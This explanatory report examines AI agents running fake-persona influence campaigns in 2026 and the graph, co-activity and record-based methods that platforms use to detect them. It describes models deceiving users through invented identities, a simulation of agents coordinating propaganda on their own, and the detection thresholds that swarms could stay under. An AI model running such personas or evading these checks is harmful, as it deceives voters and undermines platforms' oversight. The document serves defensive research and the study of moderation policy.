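A generative network model can arrange the links among an operator's own accounts, but it can't make strangers follow them. An *AI agent*, a program in which a language model operates software and completes tasks by itself, might persuade some strangers to do so by replying to them and keeping up the conversation for months. Most graph methods work only if strangers rarely follow fake accounts, so their reliability depends on whether agents have begun to gain these follows.

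### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with agents built on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, describes hundreds of agents that opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them. American officials, speaking anonymously, called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two Israeli ones to private companies.

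The campaigns were also described as crude, which could refer to the writing or to how the accounts worked together. A newer model would fix the writing, but poor coordination may last longer, and co-activity methods can use it to detect the accounts.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that operators can run open models on their own hardware, where no company can shut them down. No company can monitor how the models are used there either, so platforms have to detect the accounts from their behaviour, without the prompt records that exposed several earlier operations.

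### Who were the 80,000 followers?

The Iranian campaign worried officials most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to the Times.

Meta had probably described the same accounts a month earlier. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers an Iranian network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta and the Times both describe invented Americans, anti-Republican memes and the tagging of journalists, but neither has confirmed that this is one network.

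If Meta and the unnamed officials are describing the same Iranian network, they differ on whether AI agents ran it. Meta mentions AI only as the source of some of the content, and a few people could easily run 35 accounts by hand. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it has not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale". The claim that agents ran the accounts therefore rests on the officials, who may have seen evidence that Meta did not publish.

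Meta also doesn't identify the followers. At most 31 of them could be the network's own Instagram accounts, but operators can buy followers or established accounts that already have them. Real people may have followed for the jokes, because the personas also managed meme accounts. Following an account is also poor evidence that someone changed their mind, which persuasion experiments measure more directly.

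Meta's comments suggest that real people may have taken part. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson told the news site Axios that the engagement was "meaningful but limited" and the reach "moderate", and that prominent politicians and news organisations had turned down or ignored every proposal to collaborate. Meta probably wouldn't call engagement meaningful if it came only from fake accounts, but its description fits a wide range of possible audiences.

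The figure of 79,400 looks less remarkable next to other networks in Meta's report. The table counts every account and Page (a public profile for an organisation) that Meta removed.

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Instagram followers | Page followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | None reported |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 118 | 77,200 | 23,600 |
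| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | 248,000 | 32,500 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 38 | 5,400 | 184,200 |
| Russia, false think tank | 24 | 200 | 200 |

The network aimed at Azerbaijan posed as local news outlets and drew almost as many Instagram followers. The French and Spanish network, which Meta thinks freelancers ran for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on ads and used patriotic, non-political ones to build an audience. The fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, had AI-generated analysts with matching photos and videos. It spent $6,400 on ads and gained a few hundred followers. OpenAI had reported it earlier.

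Meta found that all of these networks used generative AI, so AI use alone can't explain why some drew hundreds of times as many followers as others. Buying ads and posing as a news outlet, both older methods, seem to have worked at least as well as anything agents may have added.

Even a small share of real followers would matter for graph detection. If 1% of the 79,400 followers were real people whom the Iranian accounts followed back, those 31 accounts would have about 800 attack edges. Trust tracing limits how many fakes can rank well, but that limit grows with the number of attack edges, so it would no longer constrain a group of 31.

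Meta could largely settle the matter by checking a sample of followers. If its staff judged 60% of 400 randomly chosen followers to be real, the true share would probably lie between 55% and 65%, assuming their judgments were accurate. Now that the accounts are gone, people outside the company can do this only if they saved the follower lists beforehand.

### IntelEye's explanation

One of the two Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. An American security official told the Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts commented on posts about Israel's coming national election and published their own posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

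IntelEye disputes the purpose attributed to its work. In a reply included in *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek said the company "does not operate influence campaigns". He called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in this case DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. He said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and had little success.

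Posting on both sides is more consistent with a test than with a campaign for one candidate, though it could also be an attempt to inflame an argument or a demonstration for future clients. Even if the aim was research, voters still saw comments from invented people shortly before an election. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by planting their invented campaigns only in a copy of Telegram's messages. Meta says it enforces its rules based on deception and coordination, whatever the content, so a research aim would probably not have protected the accounts on its platforms.

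The official and the company also disagree about where the accounts came from. If agents opened them, the platforms' registration checks failed thousands of times. If IntelEye bought them, the agents showed only that they could operate accounts that someone else had registered. Sellek's figure of one working account in ten might mean that platforms had blocked the rest, or that the seller had cheated him.

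IntelEye's accounts are probably not the Israeli network in Meta's table, even though that network included 1,044 Instagram accounts. It targeted eight countries, not including Israel, and Meta describes it as a business that probably served several clients. Its clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that suited each post, which made the network's main accounts look popular.

A search for identical text would miss comments that AI agents word differently each time, but a co-activity network could link the accounts that kept commenting on the same few posts. To rule out real fans, an analyst would have to check whether those accounts ever engaged with anything else.

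### When the model decides whom to engage

An earlier operation had already used a language model to make some of these decisions. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a customer who sold political influence as a service and used Claude to direct more than 100 social media accounts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054* dates the detection to March 2025. The accounts were on Facebook and X. Abidi writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* that Claude decided when each account would comment on, like or share a real user's post.

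The operation ran at least four campaigns, and its accounts engaged with thousands of real ones. In a graph of interactions, that would produce many links between fake and real accounts, all starting from the fakes, so an analyst would have to count the real accounts' replies and follows separately.

When a model decides separately for each persona whether and when to engage with a post, some accounts may skip it and others may reach it hours later, which can weaken co-activity evidence. But the accounts still have to serve the client, so over several weeks they are likely to favour the same people and subjects. In one campaign, the operator had accounts answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm, so a witty denial is not evidence that a person wrote it.

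### A simulation of agents that work together

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them. They simulated a platform like X with 50 agents, all running on the same language model, Llama 3.3. Ten were operators, who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

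The researchers varied what the operators knew about one another. In the first version, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted a joint plan. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds.

The researchers measured coordination in several ways, including how often the operators interacted with one another, how similar their posts were and how much they reshared the same content. The last two rows of the table are scores with a maximum of 1, which means the accounts match completely.

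| Measure among the operators | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Also agreed on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Share of possible links present (density) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

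Knowing who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on the agents as planning together. A later run with 500 agents gave consistent results, according to a university article about the paper's acceptance at The Web Conference 2026 (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*).

The first column is more surprising, because 82% of the operators' reshares went to teammates even when nobody had told them who was on their side. Each operator had nine teammates among 49 other accounts, so random resharing would have given about 18%. The operators could presumably recognise one another by the hashtag, which only they knew at the start, and by their praise for the candidate. A dense cluster may therefore form even if whoever runs the campaign doesn't link its accounts.

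The effect of knowing teammates is less certain than it looks. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix they describe the second version's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the change between the first two columns may come from those instructions, and the design can't separate their effect from that of the list of names. With three runs per version, the differences in reciprocity could also be due to chance.

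Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, expects automated campaigns to be much harder to detect. But the simulated operators left the traces that current methods look for. Their reshares overlapped about three times as much as those of the ordinary agents (0.11), and their posts were far more alike than the ordinary agents' posts, which scored 0.61–0.63 for similarity. In Ballon's article, the researchers recommend that platforms look for accounts that share the same content, quickly reinforce one another or push nearly identical stories despite having no obvious connection.

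In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the ten operators had no reason to hide, because no platform was removing accounts. They were also easy to tell apart from the ordinary agents, because accounts with the same assignment will write about the same subject. Half of the ordinary agents opposed the campaign, so it would be fairer to compare the operators with the 20 who sympathised with it. The researchers did not test a detector, so nobody knows how many of those 20 it would have flagged by mistake.

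The results on reach are modest. Ordinary agents reshared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first version and 1.19 times in the third. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the range of ordinary agents who engaged did not widen. Operators made up a fifth of the small simulated network, a share no campaign could realistically reach on a large platform. The audience was also made up of language models, which may be easier to win over than people. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents who took up the hashtag did so after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts.

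### Swarms inside real communities

The greater worry is agents that join existing communities of real people and create the impression that members independently agree on something. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, warns that swarms could do this. It defines a *swarm* as many agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal while writing differently and adapting to how people respond. The article describes what the technology makes possible and does not measure a campaign.

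A swarm like this would be hard to detect with graph methods. Like the sybils on Renren, its members need no links to each other, and friendships with real users would give them both trust and human neighbours in the graph. Detection would therefore have to rely on co-activity.

The detectability formula of Iannucci and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much co-activity could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator places five agents in each of 200 communities of 10,000 accounts. An analyst who studies one community needs an average coordination score within the group of about

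√10,000 / (5 − 1) = 25

For a typical pair of agents, that means timing so close that chance would produce it about five times in a trillion. Agents that behave at all like people would not have timing nearly that close. If a platform instead searches all 2 million accounts at once for a group of 1,000, the required score falls to √2,000,000 / 999, or about 1.4. At that score, chance alone would produce timing as close as a typical pair's about 9% of the time.

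The platform has an advantage only if agents in different communities push the same thing at similar times. If the operator gave each community its own subject and schedule, the platform would again have to search for groups of five. Outside researchers rarely have data on a whole platform, so they would often lack this advantage anyway.

So far there is little sign of swarms on this scale. Meta reports that it detected the networks it removed in the first half of 2026 through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and concludes that these methods still work against campaigns that use AI. That is good evidence that AI does not make a network undetectable, though Meta can report only the networks it found.

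Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and found that operators were mostly reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of having agents open new ones. The company suggests that operators may lack the skill to use agents this way, or that X's defences may be good enough to stop them. However, the study leaves out accounts that never openly favour Russia or China, which would make up most of a careful swarm.

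The reuse of old accounts is also weaker evidence that agents weren't involved than it first appears, because an agent can run an account it did not open. Sellek says IntelEye's agents did this. Old accounts also exist in large numbers. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks the owners were probably storing them until they were old enough to be useful.

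A sudden change can expose old accounts, as with the repurposed account Focus Lens News. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary, the operators prepared Pages months in advance, some with ordinary news, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. Simultaneous renaming is a co-activity trace that doesn't depend on the accounts' posts or connections, and a platform can search for it before the first political post appears.

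## Deciding what to remove and what to check besides the graph

A platform that finds a suspicious cluster has to decide what to do about each account in it. Acting too readily silences real people, but waiting for certainty lets the operator keep using the fake accounts. How much doubt the platform should tolerate depends on how much harm fake accounts do, and researchers disagree about how to measure that harm.

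### How much harm a missed network does

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in fairly ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, it began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it an opening. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, although there was a small shift on a finer scale of agreement. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, and then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view moved their support by 21 points.

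The covert version had few chances to work. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so. But people whose habits gave it more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The lasting difference is probably smaller than the gap between 1 point and 21, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In a side test on attitudes to social media, the effect of a similar prompt shrank by about 40% in three weeks. Even so, if one in 21 of the people a campaign approached had an open conversation and moved as far as the participants did, the average shift among everyone approached would equal that of eight weeks of covert argument.

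This is only indirect evidence about fake accounts, because the participants were using an assistant they had come to know, and a stranger on social media starts with less trust. But an operator can choose whom its accounts approach and have dozens of them make the same point, which a single chatbot cannot do.

Changing minds may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could compare the number of posts on X that mentioned both with the number in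 previous weeks. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share, but posts that mock or debunk a story contain the same words as posts by people who believe it, and so do the campaign's own posts. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, so they probably left out some that nobody noticed. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can matter anyway, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. The campaign relied on influencers to bring the stories into communities inclined to believe them, so a search for sybils would miss much of how it worked.

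In her review *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that generative AI can increase both their quantity and quality, but that questions remain about whether these operations influence public opinion. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis company Graphika, likewise found that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger.

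Most fake accounts that investigators have described had hardly any audience, so a platform can usually take its time over a cluster that nobody reads. It has more reason to hurry if real people have begun to repeat a cluster's claims, or if an election is a few days away.

### From a cluster to an action

Suppose a platform has flagged the cluster of 200 accounts from the earlier examples. Its staff could start by reviewing a random sample of 50. If they chose the 50 most suspicious accounts instead, they would learn little about the rest. They should judge the accounts without seeing the detector's scores, and someone should mix in accounts known to be real to measure how often the reviewers mistake real accounts for fake ones.

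Finding no real people in a sample leaves some doubt. If ten of the 200 accounts belonged to real people, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about one time in 20. For a group this small, staff should check every account before removing any. At the pace of the SybilRank trial at Tuenti, about 350 accounts an hour, that would take about 35 minutes, though a careful check would take longer. Sampling is more useful for clusters of tens of thousands of accounts, where it can show whether the detector is right often enough to act on.

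The platform also has to judge accounts one by one, because even a correctly identified sybil cluster can contain real people. In the TeleTwin simulation, some ordinary channels picked up a campaign's claims and then looked like part of it.

The choice of action depends on what a real user would lose from a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an account is fake, and let *k* be the harm that the action does to a real user divided by the harm that it prevents if the account is fake. Acting is better than doing nothing when

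*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

The values of *k* below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Action | *k* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the account's reach | 2 | 67% |
| Demand verification | 4 | 80% |
| Remove the account | 20 | 95% |

A platform can **limit an account's reach** by, for example, no longer recommending its posts, ignoring its likes when ranking other posts, or capping its friend requests. The platform can easily reverse this, and it can keep watching the accounts to learn who else belongs to the network. But users may never find out that their reach is limited, and then they cannot object. This milder step can therefore do more damage than it seems to if a platform uses it freely.

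**Demanding verification** gives real people a way to show that their accounts are real, and a failure to respond is new evidence that an account is fake. But real people also ignore these requests because they have stopped using the account, don't trust the company with their documents or have none. A dissident may well abandon an account rather than prove who owns it.

Removal ends the account's activity, but it does the most harm to a real user removed by mistake, who loses their contacts and years of posts. It also shows the operator which accounts the platform has found. Removing a whole network at once at least leaves the operator no time to adapt some accounts after losing others.

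A fake account with 50,000 genuine followers can do more damage than one with none, but a real person with that many followers also loses more if the platform mistakes them for a fake. This is a reason to investigate accounts with large real audiences individually, without changing the threshold.

### Appeals and error rates

An appeal works only if users know what the platform did and roughly why. The platform can name the rule and the kind of evidence, such as a shared device, without disclosing the detector's settings. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, and a user who wins should get back their followers as well as their account.

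The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account or reduce the visibility of its posts. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints about these decisions for at least six months, and they may not decide the complaints by automated means alone.

Successful appeals give a poor estimate of a platform's error rate, because many people never appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, 100 of their owners appeal and 40 win. Counting only those 40 mistakes gives an error rate of 4%. If 5% of the 900 accounts whose owners didn't appeal were also real, there would be 45 more mistakes, and the rate would be 8.5%. Operators of fake accounts can also appeal, and can use a language model to write a convincing case.

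A random audit of removals gives a better estimate of how many were mistaken. Missed fakes are harder to count, since a random sample of 400 unflagged accounts would contain only about two if 0.5% of them were fake. The platform can sample more heavily from accounts just below the threshold, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Both audits should report results by language and community, because the error rate can be 20% among a small group of activists even when it is 1% overall.

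### Records that a generated graph does not supply

A generative network model can make fake accounts' connections look real, but it does not supply the phones they use, the cards that pay for their advertisements or ten years of ordinary posts. Investigators can therefore look for the operator in device, payment and posting records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal | Cost to users |
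|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and logins | The platform, with email and phone companies | Many accounts that one source created or uses | Exposes location and routine; households and schools share connections |
| Devices | The platform | Accounts that share a phone or computer | Connects accounts that a person keeps apart for safety |
| Payments | The platform, banks and card companies | Who paid for advertisements or subscriptions | Attaches a legal name to political speech |
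| Account history | The platform, and partly the public | Changes of name, long silences, sudden new subjects | Requires keeping old or deleted material |
| AI prompts | The AI company | The session that produced a post or image | Opens private conversations to inspection |

These records are valuable mainly because they are independent of the graph. Suppose an investigator judges from density and shared activity that the 200 accounts are as likely to be fake as genuine, then finds in the login records that most of them use the same two devices. If 30% of fake networks and 0.5% of genuine groups share devices this way (invented figures), the odds that the accounts are fake rise to 60 to 1. High reciprocity would have barely changed the odds, because accounts that densely follow one another usually have it, whether they belong to a club or to an operator.

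A shared record can still have an innocent explanation. Members of a genuine club might all have signed up on the club's computer, and everyone in a university hall may appear to use one internet address. As with density, an investigator has to check how common the pattern is among real groups of the same kind.

Platform records are also better evidence of where a network operates than of who is behind it. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that Twitter might be confident from internet addresses, login patterns and device data that a network was working from China, but could not always establish who ran it or whether the government directed it. Outside researchers could follow a network across several platforms, and their evidence did not always support Twitter's conclusions.

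Collecting device and login data reduces everyone's privacy, because a platform has to gather it from all its users to find the few who operate fake accounts. Companies can limit this harm by deleting the records after a fixed period, storing scrambled identifiers that still allow matching, and giving access only to investigators with a specific case. However, deleting records sooner can remove useful evidence, because operators sometimes prepare accounts months or years before using them.

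### Tips from AI companies

AI companies and platforms can share information to match the person who asked for a post with the account that published it. Anthropic says it passed intelligence about the operations it disrupted to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not explain when that is. The useful information is often narrow, such as an image fingerprint, a web address or a list of account names, and companies can share it without handing over whole conversations.

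A tip of this kind shouldn't lead to automatic removal. Many real people use chatbots to write their posts, so a match proves where the text came from but not that anyone lied. If one company wrongly labels a customer as an operator and five platforms trust the label, that person could lose every account in a day and not know whom to ask. Platforms should treat each tip as a lead, look for their own evidence, and record how often they find it.

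Tips may also stop coming. OpenAI found it ironic that two Chinese operations used American models to attack American AI, since Chinese strategy emphasises open models that run locally. OpenAI could not tell why they did so, but tips will not cover operators who run such models themselves.

### X's location label

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based. X infers the location from where users "often connect", according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*, and displays it beside the account's creation date and the source of its app. The label gives outsiders a little of the login data that normally only platforms can see.

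The label quickly raised doubts about some prominent accounts. *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (Axios, 2025) reports that some supposed fans of Donald Trump with thousands of followers seemed to operate from abroad, and that X's payments to popular accounts could explain this. Fortune (2025) found no evidence tying these accounts to foreign states. Someone abroad who poses as an American for money is deceiving readers, but is not necessarily part of a campaign.

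The label works better as a check on accounts already under suspicion. Linvill told Michigan Public (2025) about accounts that posed as British citizens and commented on Scottish independence. His team had long suspected that Iran's government controlled them, and X's label for one of them now read "Connected via Iran Android App". A real Scot could be living in Iran, but the label supported a suspicion that Linvill had formed from other evidence.

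Errors matter much more if people use the label to search for foreigners among all accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, promised that an update would make it nearly 99.99% accurate, though Outlook Business gives the promised figure as roughly 99%. Fortune (2025) says nobody could independently verify the 99.99% figure. The first figure would leave 10,000 wrong labels per 100 million accounts, and the second would leave a million. The label placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. Travel and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, can also cause errors, and operators have more reason than most people to use a VPN.

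The label also creates risks for people who criticise their governments. X lets users in countries that punish speech show only a region, such as South Asia. That helps, but even a region narrows the search for someone who had disclosed nothing before. X exempts government accounts altogether, which Bier says is to protect leaders from terrorism. A country label that could endanger leaders could also endanger dissidents, who don't have bodyguards.

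### Proof that a person owns the account

Douceur thought that stopping sybils required a central authority, and a platform can act as one by asking users for a government document or a live video. The company World goes further and scans people's irises so that each person can register only once. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in the country.

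Researchers have also proposed *personhood credentials*, digital tokens that let people prove they have registered with a trusted issuer without revealing who they are. These would protect users' privacy from the platform much better than sending it a copy of a passport. But the issuer still has to keep enough information about each person to refuse them a second token.

A limit on tokens would make large networks more expensive. An operator with 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people willing to lend their credentials. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, that would cost $20,000, slightly less than the $21,400 that Meta says the French and Spanish network spent on advertisements. Such a price would discourage a small-scale scammer but not a state. A credential also doesn't prove who writes the posts, since its owner can let an AI agent run the account.

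The case against identity checks is strongest where the government runs the campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines Mali and Ethiopia, and describes how digital influence in Ethiopia can become part of organised state efforts to manage public opinion. Such a state could give its own operators genuine identity documents. It might also demand the names of everyone else who had registered with identity documents.

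Platforms can limit the harm of identity checks by requiring them only when an account does something that multiplies its influence, such as buying political advertisements or sending thousands of friend requests. Someone who reads and occasionally comments would never have to identify themselves. But a large network of accounts that each comment only occasionally might never trigger a check.

### Researchers' access to platform data

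Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can request public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study serious risks to society, including harm to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

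With access to a platform's internal data, vetted researchers could compare removed networks with real groups and check a random sample of removals, so the platform would not be the only judge of its own decisions.

Researcher access also has drawbacks. Follow graphs reveal religion, sexuality and politics even without names, and researchers can lose data or misuse it. Platforms may ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and detection methods can fall under both. Vetting addresses some of these problems, but it takes time, and a study that starts after a campaign has ended can't help anyone respond to it.

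Researchers without such access have less to work with. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the Clemson team mostly counted messages instead of collecting millions of them, and read a large sample only as a check. This method intrudes little on users' privacy and was enough to measure how far the Zelenskyy stories spread. It could not show which accounts belonged to the same operator, because message counts don't identify the accounts that posted them.

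Platforms can also choose to publish what they remove, without waiting for a law. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave outside researchers posts from six networks that it had connected to China and Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. This release was far more informative than X's announcement in August 2026, which included no data. But a platform that publishes accounts it removed by mistake falsely labels real people as foreign agents, so it should release the data only after appeals, or to researchers who promise confidentiality.

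### The dispute over censorship

US officials now disagree about whether outsiders should have helped platforms find foreign campaigns at all. DiResta's *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* recounts how Sarah Rogers, who oversees public diplomacy at the State Department, raised the issue in 19 posts on X on 21 August 2026. Rogers charged that the department's Global Engagement Center, a now-closed office for countering foreign propaganda, had joined a "censorship-by-proxy operation" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers that the Stanford Internet Observatory started.

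Critics of the partnership point to how closely the two worked. Red Badger (2026), in *New evidence of Obama and Biden’s scheme to spy on Americans*, reposted on a forum an article making their case from the partisan site Revolver News. The article reports that a Global Engagement Center employee planned to work on the partnership "nearly full time" until election day, and that people celebrated in internal emails when Twitter and TikTok took "quick action". It presents this as evidence of a direct government pipeline into the platforms. Its language is heavily partisan, but the two quotations, if accurate, describe more than occasional contact.

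DiResta helped run the partnership and is therefore a party to the dispute. She writes that the full documents show the center sent 15 tips relevant to the partnership's election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. By her account, the researchers did their own analysis and passed nine of the tips to platforms, which made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent. She adds that none of the tips asked anyone to censor anything.

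If the numbers are right, they are strong evidence against a large censorship operation, but some concern remains. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel pressure from a polite suggestion, and officials who celebrate a removal plainly wanted it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about official contacts with platforms, the Supreme Court did not settle where persuasion becomes coercion, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

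The dispute matters for detection because groups of real activists can look coordinated. If officials could send a platform any cluster they disliked, co-activity methods would give those officials a technical reason to act against opponents. To address both sides' concerns, officials could put every tip in writing, and platforms could publish how many tips they receive and how many they act on, and act only on evidence that an account deceives people about who runs it, whatever its opinions.

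The two sides disagree less about publicizing takedowns. Rogers praised X's August takedown as a shift toward "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta agreed that exposure was good but said it wasn't a shift, because the Stanford observatory had published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. She blames the accusations of censorship for ending that work. Without it, outsiders can check fewer of the platforms' claims.

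### Seeing bots everywhere

People can also be too willing to believe that accounts are fake. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent among supporters of Donald Trump, the British party Reform UK and the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Six of these posts together drew 6.3 million views.

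Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces the most cited evidence to a chart showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had dropped to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart didn't measure social media accounts. One popular version showed the chart next to Reform UK's logo.

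Graphika then counted posts and found that 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart, with no platform or source given, in which AfD activity fell by 56%, and the newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim.

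Graphika sells this kind of monitoring, and its count can't rule out a small Russian presence. If 40 typical accounts had gone quiet, the total would have fallen by about 4%. It did fall by that much, but so it does in an ordinary week. The communities kept their active accounts and heaviest posters, though, which contradicts the claim that they had collapsed. Even a steady count wouldn't prove that no Russian operators were there, since they might not depend on Yandex.

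Wrongly suspecting bots is also harmful, because it gives people a reason to ignore voters they disagree with. Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, where the outage may simply have cut off ordinary users.
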